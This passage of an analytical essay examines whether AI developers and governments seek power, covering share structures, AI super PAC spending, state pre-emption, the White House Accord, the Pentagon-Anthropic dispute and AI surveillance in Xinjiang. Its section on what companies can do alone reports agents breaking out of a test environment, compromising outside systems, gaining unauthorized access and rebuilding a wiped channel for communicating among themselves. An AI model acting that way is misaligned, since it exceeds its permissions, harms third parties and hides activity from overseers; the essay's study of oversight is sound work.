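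That is reassuring only if the state remains independent of the companies. Amodei worries that it may not, because data centres now account for a substantial part of American growth and tie the government's interests to those of the technology companies. In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he recalls the East India Company and the American Gilded Age as cases where some companies captured the state or began to behave like one. Companies could gain a government's powers this way without having to build their own.

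He thinks that ordinary corporate governance, which exists to protect shareholders and prevent fraud, is unlikely to be enough for AI companies. He suggests that AI companies publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware, not to let individuals use huge amounts of computing power without accountability, and not to use their products as propaganda for themselves. Outsiders could then hold a company to its promises, but they would need a way to find out if it broke them. In the later essay he gives the Long-Term Benefit Trust as one example of such accountability, and says the industry should look for mechanisms that go further.

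In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) describes a choice between a future in which "a small handful of companies" control superintelligence and one in which power is spread among many people. He prefers the second and wants to put AI in as many hands as possible. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) describes his principles as more political than OpenAI's 2018 charter and less concerned with a distant AGI.

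But people can have access to AI without controlling it. A subscriber can use a model to start a business or challenge a parking fine, but cannot decide how OpenAI trains it or stop OpenAI from withdrawing it. Altman recognizes this and wants democratic processes, not AI companies alone, to settle the key decisions about AI. He does not say which processes. He also reserves the right to change the principles, promising only to be open about it. He can imagine periods when OpenAI would have to trade some of people's empowerment for more resilience against AI's dangers.

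Critics suspect that such warnings are self-serving. The Decoder reports the accusation that Anthropic stokes fear to limit competition, and The New Republic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Wants Us to Think He's Building a God* argues that Amodei wants to write his own rules, as every chief executive does. A warning can be sincere and still benefit the person who gives it, so neither the warnings nor the suspicions are good evidence of motive. The share structure is better evidence, because somebody had to design a 50.1% vote. Amodei said in an interview reported by Fortune (2026) that power had become concentrated in his industry "almost overnight, almost by accident". Accident may well explain how Anthropic came to lead the industry, and Alchian would have agreed that luck produces some very big winners, but it does not explain the vote.

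Amodei also writes that those at the forefront of the AI boom should be willing to give away their wealth and power. Anthropic's founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, and they have given the trust the right to choose most of the board, which is a real concession. But the Class F share carries no economic rights, and its voting power does not depend on how many other shares the founders own, so they could give away nearly all their wealth and still hold 50.1% of the votes.

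### Capital, mission and the worse rival

Altman defends OpenAI's huge purchases of computing power, made while its revenue was relatively small, as a way to make AI cheap enough for everyone. The need for capital explains why OpenAI had to offer investors a return, but much less about who should be in charge. OpenAI has kept raising money with its nonprofit in control, and Anthropic expects the public to buy shares that come with hardly any influence. Investors might have refused such terms in 2019, when hardly anyone was making money from these models, but developers can now raise capital under several forms of control, so they have some choice.

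Anthropic justifies the founders' votes by saying in its filing that they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards" of its mission. The elected leaders Bermeo describes appeal to a mandate from voters, whereas Anthropic's founders chose the mission and then named themselves as the people best qualified to protect it. They may be right, and the trust does give others a say.

Developers' main defence is that someone worse would otherwise take the lead. "If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast," Amodei writes, and if every democracy stopped, authoritarian countries would continue. In January he called even a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable", though he thought export controls might give democracies a few years. By October, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic was willing to slow down only if the rest of the industry did too, and said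 it would lose to its rivals unless it developed AI that could improve itself.

This may accurately describe a collective-action trap, but it also implies that these companies seek power deliberately. If others would build the same technology almost as quickly, a careful company's main reason to build it is to have influence that a careless one would otherwise have. That plan fails if the company falls behind, so it aims to be ahead, even if only as a means to safety. That alone does not make it an aggrandizer, because it can try to win without weakening checks on power.

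Some evidence suggests that a developer can go against what its allies and investors might prefer and still prosper. Amodei says many people told him to stop contradicting the US government on AI regulation and export controls, because it could bring unfavourable treatment. In the year that Anthropic ignored this advice, its valuation rose more than sixfold. This does not show that Anthropic could have stopped building powerful models, which would have hurt its business far more than expressing an unpopular opinion.

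Fear of leaving AGI to a worse rival has also led people to found new AI companies. OpenAI's founders did not want to leave AGI to Google. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, and Musk founded xAI after falling out with OpenAI. Each new company could justify itself by pointing to the others, and gave them a reason to hurry.

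## What developers do when all rivals could be restrained together

Like the ten firms in the automation trap, a developer that builds risky AI only because its rivals do should welcome a rule that restrains them all at once. An aggrandizer would resist such a rule because it would lose the freedom it wants. How developers respond to joint restraint therefore tests the claim that competition leaves them no choice.

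A developer's stated support for regulation is weak evidence that it is trapped, because an aggrandizer can also claim to support it. Suppose 90% of trapped developers would publicly call for regulation, and 70% of aggrandizers would too, because voters like to hear it. If someone initially thought the two types equally likely, hearing a developer make this call should raise their estimate that it is trapped only from 50% to 56%. Now suppose 20% of trapped developers would spend tens of millions of dollars to elect people who would regulate them, but only 4% of aggrandizers would. Seeing a developer do this should raise the same initial estimate to 83%. These percentages are invented, but spending is stronger evidence than public statements whenever insincere developers are much less willing to spend money on getting regulation than to call for it.

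Even expensive actions can be misleading evidence of a developer's motives. A large developer may support a rule because its smaller competitors cannot afford to comply. It may oppose a rule because it is badly drafted or leaves foreign rivals unrestrained. Or it may not be trapped by competition, and may oppose the rule because it expects to earn more without it. A profit motive does not rule out aggrandizement if the developer's plan for making the profit depends on defeating the rule.

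### The campaign against Alex Bores

The most expensive fight over AI in the 2026 US elections was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. One candidate, state assembly member Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, a New York law on the safety of advanced AI. According to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), a network called Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and a rival network, Public First, spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost by 39% to 35% to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

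Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, is a group of super PACs, American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. It opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development", as quoted in Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave it $25 million. Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their venture capital firm, an investor in OpenAI, together gave $50 million. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that the network claims to have raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but that its main committee reported only $50.3 million to the election regulator. Its nonprofit arm can run advertisements about AI policy without naming its donors, so outsiders cannot trace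 all of the money.

Leading the Future wants a single national set of AI rules that overrides state laws. A trapped developer might want that too, and it would be a reason to oppose a state law like the RAISE Act. It is a weaker reason to keep the law's co-author, Bores, out of Congress, where national rules would be written. Bores might have voted against overriding state laws, so opposing him could still fit the network's goal. But the candidates it has supported suggest that it also cares how strict the national rules are. Reuters found that it had sent money to two Republicans, Julia Letlow in Louisiana and Amanda McKinney in Washington state, whose campaign websites oppose "heavy-handed" regulation of AI.

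Unlike opposing a bill, spending against a legislator can also affect other legislators, who can see what happened to Bores and may decide to leave AI alone. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, traces the method to the cryptocurrency industry, which built up a large fund, punished candidates who wanted to regulate it, and gave money to possible allies in both parties. If Leading the Future was doing the same, it was trying to make legislators less willing to regulate, not only to stop one law.

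It is less clear that OpenAI was doing so. The company has said that the Brockmans gave the money in a personal capacity, and by List and Pettit's standard, a personal gift is good evidence about Brockman but weaker evidence about OpenAI.

OpenAI's employees seem to have minded anyway. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that the couple had originally promised $50 million. Brockman wrote to staff that the super PAC "keeps reflecting on the company" and that he had no plans to give more at this time, according to a New York Times report quoted in Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) credits pressure from staff for his decision. That pressure restrained an executive and cost Leading the Future $25 million, whereas in 2023 the staff's threat to leave had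 protected Altman from the board.

Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, which leaves open what he thought of its aim. The results were mixed. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". But before the general election, The New York Times, as quoted by Common Dreams, found that candidates supported by the four main AI super PACs had almost always won. It also found that the two networks had put $52.6 million into seats unlikely to change party, though such seats often have fierce primaries. Whether or not the money decided those races, the winners will probably remember who gave it. Leading the Future plans to keep spending in the 2028 campaign, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham,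 who lost*.

### Meta's money in the states

Meta's spending is easier to attribute because the company paid directly. Freeman (2026), in *Meta Funnels $65M Into California Super PACs to Boost Tech-Friendly Candidates*, reports that Meta gave $45 million in September 2025 to a committee that can work in several states, and $20 million to another for California elections. Meta had warned that California's legislators were advancing overly burdensome laws on AI and technology. The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians* adds that Meta was concerned about a patchwork of state rules, and notes that state races are relatively cheap to influence.

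A state law is already a modest form of joint restraint. It can bind every developer that serves people in the state, wherever it is based, so Meta would lose little ground to its rivals by complying. Friendlier state legislators could pass fewer rules but could not write a national one, so electing them would be an odd remedy if Meta objected only to inconsistency between states.

This looks more like resistance to regulation than like a company trapped by competition and asking for help. It does not show that Meta wants power over anyone, since lower costs would be reason enough to resist. But Zuckerberg controls the shareholder vote, so he cannot easily say that investors forced him. *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026) reports that Meta took back $25 million of the $65 million in October 2026. The refund may mean only that the committees had not found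 a good use for the money.

### What would replace the state laws

A single national law could restrain American developers more evenly than fifty state laws. The Trump administration, trade groups and members of Congress have all proposed overriding ("pre-empting") state laws, but their proposals differ greatly in what would replace them. Most of the dates below come from Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), and the terms of the June draft come from Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

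| Date | Proposal | What developers would face instead |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate removed from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 | No new federal safety rules |
| December 2025 | Executive order creating a task force to challenge state laws in court | No new federal safety rules |
| March 2026 | White House framework for legislation | A "minimally burdensome national standard" |
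| June 2026 | Bipartisan House draft freezing state laws on AI development for three years | Audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, barring new state duties on audits, incident reports and disclosure of risks | Federal rules on the largest models |
| November 2026 | Revised outline of the FRONTIER Act | Federal rules as a minimum, with stricter state laws left standing |

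A trapped developer would have had little reason to want the 2025 proposals, because they would have removed rules that bound its rivals and added none. The June draft at least offered something in exchange. Even so, 203 state legislators wrote against the freeze. One of them, Doug Fiefia of Utah, later said that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

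The industry's complaint about conflicting laws is at least partly valid, and a company can sincerely want a single set of rules. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, points out that some online safety laws make companies verify users' ages while others restrict the personal information they would need to do it. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131.

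CCIA also estimates, based on its own assumptions, that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal government by about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of this is tax revenue that the group expects from faster adoption of AI. Joint restraint would deliberately give up that speed, so using the figure to argue against state laws is inconsistent with wishing that everyone could slow down.

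The conflict is also less obvious in the laws that matter most for AI developers. Utah's HB 286, a bill Fiefia wrote, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and required the largest developers of those models to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. The FRONTIER Act uses the same threshold and covers much the same subjects, so a developer that complied with one could probably reuse much of that work for the other. HB 286 died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), so in that case a government rather than a developer publicly led the opposition.

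xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and so did the Justice Department. The state rewrote the law before any court had ruled, and in May 2026 the governor signed a version based mainly on giving people notice. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) quotes the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which thinks the new version lacks "many important safety and testing requirements". A lawsuit takes more effort than a statement, so it is evidence that xAI resists at least some common rules. But xAI may have sued because the original law was unworkable, and Colorado's decision to replace it gives that explanation some support.

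The fight over the FRONTIER Act may distinguish the motives better. Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in November. Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, is now rewriting it to override only weaker state laws and to require audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Her Republican co-author has not yet agreed to the changes. Trump has repeatedly rejected sweeping federal legislation, and the Democrats have too few seats to override a veto alone.

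A company that dislikes inconsistent state laws could fairly object to Trahan's minimum standard, since states could still add to it. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, proposes that Congress find the strongest state protections and match them nationally, which would give companies a common standard without weakening anyone's safeguards. A developer that opposed both proposals could hardly cite inconsistency as its reason.

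### Paying to be regulated

Anthropic has funded the other side, giving at least $40 million to Public First Action, which opposes pre-emption, according to Reuters. Amodei, who calls pre-emption "too blunt", gave Public First another $1 million. Anthropic gave money to a nonprofit in the network on the condition that it not be spent on elections, Sledge reports, so it is hard to tell how much of the spending for Bores came from the company.

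Public First also sent $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, a California state senator running for Congress. Wiener wrote SB 1047, a 2024 state bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm. OpenAI and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for amendments and then concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Musk supported the bill, so xAI's later lawsuit in Colorado is less likely to reflect opposition to all state AI laws. California's governor vetoed the bill.

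Critics suspect that companies like Anthropic support regulation to keep competitors out. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has warned that companies could use safety concerns to lobby for an anti-competitive "moat", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). This could happen because the same compliance cost is a larger share of a small company's revenue. If a rule costs every developer $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $10 billion loses 0.2% of it, while a company with revenue of $100 million loses 20%.

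The bills in dispute mostly avoid this. The FRONTIER Act would not apply to a small developer that never trains a model above the threshold, and the Utah bill reserved its heaviest duties for companies earning at least $500 million a year. The suspicion is more plausible for a medium-sized company about to cross the threshold, which would face new costs just as it began to compete with the leaders.

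Anthropic's $40 million in donations is also less of a sacrifice than it seems, since it is about 0.03% of the $131 billion that Mowshowitz says the company has on hand. The political risk may be greater, because the money went to opposing a policy of the administration in office. The donations are still among the best evidence that any developer would accept common rules, since the rules would apply to Anthropic. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in political gifts from AI companies, executives and investors. Anthropic's donations show why that total can't by itself measure how hard the industry resists regulation, since it includes money from both sides.

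But disclosure, audits and incident reports would not slow a developer down much. A company that supports them shows it is willing to be watched, but it could still refuse to stop when asked. A better test of whether competition traps developers is whether they would accept a common limit on how fast they build.

### Agreeing that the pace is too fast

In September 2026 Amodei wrote that the industry must improve its most advanced models more slowly. In January he had still thought a substantial slowdown was untenable. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) collects the replies. Altman agreed. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thought the direction was right but the details still needed work.

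Together these leaders described a situation much like a collective-action trap. Each company can slow itself but not the others, and a company that paused alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world any safer. Amodei doubted that an agreement among democracies would go far while they felt they had to stay ahead of China, and he thought stronger global agreements unlikely. These are reasonable grounds for not expecting joint restraint soon, but they also mean that he could call for restraint with little risk of being bound by it.

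Rosenbacke and colleagues believe what the leaders say. They argue that people give control away one delegation at a time, in organizations where nobody is in a position to refuse, and they explicitly say that greed is not the explanation. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they offer an account in which nobody deliberately takes power. Part of their evidence is an estimate by The Information, a technology news site, that Anthropic signed agreements for up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August 2026. They think investors who have paid for speed will not let the companies slow down.

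The investors may well object, but Anthropic chose to sign the agreements. A company that signs them while calling for a slower industry may be sincere and afraid of falling behind, but each agreement makes it more expensive for the company to slow down later.

Rosenbacke and colleagues use a stricter definition of control, under which somebody has control only if they can notice that something is seriously wrong, object, halt the system and undo the decision, and would face consequences for failing to act. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to give outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's. The evaluators could detect a problem and object to it, but the promises don't give them the power to stop anything.

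Anthropic compares its plan to bank supervision. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that the comparison leaves out most of what makes supervisors powerful. A bank does not choose whether to pay its supervisor, and the supervisor can escalate from questions to warnings to orders, and finally freeze a product or block a dividend. Rosenbacke and colleagues could not find any AI company that had described who outside the company could stop it.

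Microsoft's AI division published a draft code of conduct that month with a similar gap. Under the code, the division's models must never resist correction or shutdown. This would be a welcome restraint on the models if it worked, but the code does not specify who could make Microsoft shut one down.

### What a company can do alone

Whether competition excuses a company's refusal depends on how much ground it would lose to rivals by agreeing. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend a first step that would lose it very little. Each company would publish the names of the people who can halt a training run or a release. For each new model, it would also publish how long the model took to build and how long independent reviewers took to check it. This would reveal how the company makes decisions but not how its models work, so rivals would learn little they could use. Later, contracts and then laws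 would give an outsider the power to stop a company.

They present this as a start on better governance, but it could also test developers' motives. A developer can fairly say that pausing for a year would hand the market to its competitors, but not that publishing a list of names would. Competition would therefore be a weak reason for refusing to publish, though the developer may fear lawsuits or embarrassment.

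Developers have already disclosed embarrassing incidents without an agreement. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests. It found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. Looking for such cases and disclosing them brings bad publicity, but it does not put a company months behind its rivals.

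A pause delays a company's work, and what we can infer from it depends on who pauses and why. A company that leads its nearest rival by four months can stop for two and still be ahead. Its pause would show that the leader has some room to choose, but a company in third place might not. Even a company that cares only about profit may pause because its latest model is dangerous to sell, much as a carmaker recalls a car with bad brakes. The strongest evidence against the force of competition would be a long pause by a company with a working product while its rivals carried on.

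Anthropic appears willing to slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. A company trapped by competition would set this condition, but a company seeking power could also set it comfortably, because it depends on rivals and may never be met. One way to tell them apart would be to see whether the company works to bring the condition about, for example by drafting an agreement its rivals could sign and naming the inspectors it would admit. Even enemies can make such agreements. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites.

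The OpenAI incident also shows that stopping is only useful if someone understands what went wrong. Otherwise, a company could pause and resume many times and be no safer. Engineers noticed some of the agents' unauthorized traffic in May but did not grasp its significance until an audit in July. OpenAI wiped the message board the agents had been using to communicate, but when evaluations restarted, the agents built another within days.

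### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies that compete with or supply one another signed a common set of promises. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, to use the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI. It is one page long. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) and Baker Botts set out its four layers:

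1. Controls inside each company monitor its models during training and use, and try to stop them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and fixes them if they do not.
3. An outside auditor checks both.
4. An independent committee of the board reads the audit reports and enforces any repairs.

The Accord has no enforcement mechanism, although Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

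On 3 December the companies met officials and agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have the board committee meet by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They plan to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) reports.

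Rivals signed the Accord together, but it restrains them very little. A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty, a developer that did not sign has promised nothing, and the Accord does not limit how fast anyone builds. A trapped developer would have signed because the Accord was better than nothing, and an aggrandizer would have signed in the hope of avoiding a law, so a signature is almost no evidence of whether a developer is trapped or aggrandizing.

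The auditor may be the weakest layer, since each company hires its own. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books while Enron paid it millions. They would prefer to pay inspectors from a common fund that no single company controls. The board committee would have more authority, but staff and investors may side with the executives when the committee uses it against them, as OpenAI's directors found in 2023.

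The Accord could still make the companies' later behaviour easier to interpret. Once they have voluntarily hired outside auditors, a law requiring them to do so would cost them little extra and would also bind competitors who never signed. A company trapped by competition should welcome such a law. A signatory that lobbied against the audit rules in the FRONTIER Act would have to explain why, since it could not object to the audits themselves. It might have a reasonable objection, such as excessive fines or a vague definition of an incident. If it doesn't, the most likely explanation is that it wants to be able to stop the audits later.

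Developers who want binding rules would also have public support. In a CNBC poll, 52% of registered voters thought companies should pause the development of advanced AI until Congress passes rules, and 32% thought they should continue, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. A company that asked Congress to limit how fast all developers can move might not succeed, given Trump's opposition, but it could no longer claim that the public would reject such a limit.

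| Developer | Act | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Executives' calls for federal safety rules; Altman's agreement with Amodei | Little either way, because both cost almost nothing |
| OpenAI | Brockman's $25 million to Leading the Future | Resistance to restraint, more clearly by Brockman than by the company |
| OpenAI | Brockman's withdrawal of a second $25 million | Employees can still restrain an executive |
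| Anthropic | At least $40 million to a group opposing pre-emption | A trap, moderately: the rules would bind Anthropic too, but would not slow it much |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Promise of access for outside evaluators | A trap, weakly: the evaluators could not stop anything |
| Anthropic | Up to $517 billion in agreements for computing power | Fear of falling behind, or ambition; either way, a later slowdown costs more |
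| Meta | $65 million for state elections, $25 million of it later refunded | Resistance to restraint, though profit would explain it |
| xAI | Lawsuit over Colorado's AI Act | Resistance to restraint, unless the law was unworkable |
| xAI | Musk's support for SB 1047 and for Amodei's essay | A trap, weakly |
| Google DeepMind | Hassabis's qualified agreement with Amodei | Little either way |
| All five | Signing the White House Accord, directly or through a parent company | Nothing yet |

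## Governments that automate in order to control

The aggrandizer description fits a ruler more easily than an AI developer, since Bermeo wrote about governments. A ruler's subordinates may also refuse to use force, a check that few companies face. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament. Its officers refused, and the coup collapsed within days. The officers had no legal veto, but they could block the assault because the plotters could not take the building by themselves.

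Kulveit and colleagues think that this dependence restrains every government, even a totalitarian one. If a government badly mistreats the population its soldiers come from, the soldiers may overthrow it or stand aside while someone else does. Officials use their own judgement when they apply the law, and most people pay their taxes without being forced to. Replacing a soldier or an official with an obedient machine removes the chance of refusal, even if the machine does the job no better.

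### Governments that do not need taxpayers

Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government relies mainly on outside income, such as oil revenue, instead of taxes on its citizens. People who pay little tax tend to take less part in politics, and the government can use its income to keep the army and the elite loyal. Kulveit and colleagues expect taxes on AI profits to have a similar effect.

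Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on people's work, and a harsh crackdown causes a quarter of that work to stop. The government loses 20% of its revenue. If only 10% of its revenue came from those taxes, the same crackdown would cost it 2.5%.

Researchers disagree about how much oil harms democracy. Norway stayed democratic after finding oil, probably because it already had strong institutions. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found that growing resource wealth did not generally make them more authoritarian. But a government with oil money depends less on taxpayers while still needing officials and soldiers. AI could free a government from depending on all three, so the record of oil states may understate the danger from AI.

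If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income to replace lost wages, people can still buy food, but this could add to the problem by making them dependent on a government that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden", because people's security would then depend entirely on the state continuing to act in their interest.

### Three reasons to automate a state

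Kulveit and colleagues name three incentives for governments to adopt AI. The first is rivalry with other states, which may gain an advantage in defence or economic planning by handing more decisions to machines. The second is efficiency, since AI can process more information than officials and may cost less. The third is what they call enhanced control. AI systems that a ruler can control do not take bribes, challenge him out of personal conviction or "form independent power bases".

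Rivalry and efficiency fit well with an account in which nobody deliberately takes power, because a minister can automate for either reason without wanting to weaken a check on government power. Enhanced control is harder to reconcile with that account. A ruler who buys AI because his officials might disobey him wants to remove a check on his power. He would be disappointed if the software worked perfectly but the officials could still refuse his orders.

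This is consistent with Kulveit and colleagues' argument, which allows for people who want power. Their own list includes a motive that Bermeo would recognize, so their theory isn't about impersonal pressure alone.

The three incentives can also motivate a single purchase. A system that reads a million tax returns saves money and removes a million chances for an official to use discretion. To find out which motive mattered, we have to look at what governments did and whom it affected.

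### Cutting the American civil service

Soon after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, his administration began to shrink the federal workforce. In February it ordered agencies to hire no more than one person for every four who left. Its official aim was to remove waste and bloat. In August Scott Kupor, who ran the federal personnel office, expected the workforce to shrink by about 300,000 employees, roughly one in eight, by the end of the year, and said most of them were leaving voluntarily.

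Carrier and Carothers (2025), in *U.S. Democratic Backsliding in Comparative Perspective*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, also describe a political purpose. They call the Trump administration's first seven months a clear attempt at executive aggrandizement on three levels: within the executive branch; against Congress, the courts and the states; and against critics in society. Within the executive branch, Trump dismissed seventeen inspectors general, who investigate wrongdoing in government agencies. He also fired the head of the office that protects whistleblowers and made it easier to dismiss ordinary staff. These people were a check because they could object to an unlawful order or report it.

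Carrier and Carothers compare Trump with leaders in Brazil, Ecuador, El Salvador, Hungary, India, Poland and Turkey. They find that he moved faster than most but had done less lasting damage to institutions. He also focused unusually hard on the executive branch. Viktor Orbán did not need to focus on his own branch, because his party won 68% of the seats in Hungary's parliament in 2010 and could change the constitution. An American president has fewer ways to rewrite the rules, but he commands a large bureaucracy whose internal rules restrain him, so it makes sense to start with the bureaucracy.

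None of these dismissals required AI. In 1981 Ronald Reagan removed all the inspectors general he had inherited, though he later rehired some. Leaders who want an obedient bureaucracy can also expand it, as Rafael Correa did when he doubled the number of ministries in Ecuador's cabinet over ten years. Some aggrandizement that uses AI would go ahead without it, perhaps more slowly, but some is possible only because AI removes the need for cooperation from many people who might refuse.

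On the available evidence, the workforce cuts belong to the first kind. In February 2025 federal employees received an email asking what they had done the previous week, and NBC News reported a plan to have a language model assess their answers. Elon Musk, the public face of the cuts, said that no such model was needed. Nextgov reported, citing the federal chief information officer, that by August the administration hoped AI could make up for some of the lost staff. This hope came after the staff had left, so AI doesn't seem to have made the cuts possible. But if AI does the work well enough, later presidents won't have to hire those people back.

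Courts and Congress slowed the cuts but did not stop them. In July 2025 the Supreme Court let agencies proceed with their plans for mass layoffs while a lawsuit continued. In November Congress reversed the layoffs made during that autumn's government shutdown and barred new ones until the end of January 2026. Neither decision dealt with the use of AI to replace officials.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

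In 2026 a company's contract limiting how the American government could use AI came under dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, under terms that forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine kills without a person making the decision. Judge Rita Lin described the resulting dispute in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the terms and could not see directly how the military used the model.

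In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. It thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that lawmakers had not written existing surveillance law with AI's abilities in mind. A search that is legal to run on one person may have a very different effect when AI can run it on a million people in an afternoon.

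On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would either label it a risk to the military supply chain or use an emergency law to compel it. He said the department had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power" over it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

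One argument for the administration is that, unlike Anthropic, the president was elected. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a military cannot plan properly if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. Anthropic could even be seen as the side seeking power, since its terms would have limited what an elected government could do.

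But the terms gave Anthropic no authority over anyone else's software. The department could have bought from another company, and Anthropic repeatedly offered to help it switch. A supplier's refusal, like that of the KGB officers in 1991, restrains a government only as long as the government cannot easily find someone else, and by Hegseth's own account the department could easily find another supplier.

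Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had wanted to make an example of it. Hegseth had proposed a measure that would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security days before he called it a danger. His department was still trying to agree a contract with the company straight after he did so. Government lawyers had also backed away from the claim that Anthropic could tamper with its software after delivery.

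Anthropic lost a separate case about a similar designation under another law when the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered authorized. The majority accepted that the company's intentions might be noble but held that the law applies to what a supplier does, whatever its reasons. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

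The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude and forbid contractors to use it in work for the department, but the ruling leaves other agencies free to use it. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case, since it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

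Congress has been slower. Several Democrats introduced bills to limit military AI, and on 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee put a version of the rules into its draft of the annual defence bill. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that commanders would have to be able to supervise an autonomous weapon and switch it off, and that AI could never decide to launch a nuclear weapon. The committee also urged the military to "maximize uses" of such technology. Its draft would have the Pentagon's weapons-testing office check that these systems work, though the Pentagon asked this year to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

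The House passed its own defence bill in July by 219 votes to 206. A Senate vote to begin debate had failed a week earlier (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*), and the full Senate had still not passed a version by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). Judges have so far ruled on whether the government may punish a supplier for setting limits, but Congress has not yet decided what those limits should be.

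### Policing Xinjiang

The best-documented use of AI for political control is in Xinjiang, the region of north-west China where most Uyghurs, a largely Muslim people, live. Police there used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform from about 2016. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the platform's phone app for officers for its 2019 report, *China's Algorithms of Repression*. The platform combines data from cameras, phones and identity checks with information officers enter, and flags people for investigation. People could attract attention just by using an unusual amount of electricity or avoiding the front door.

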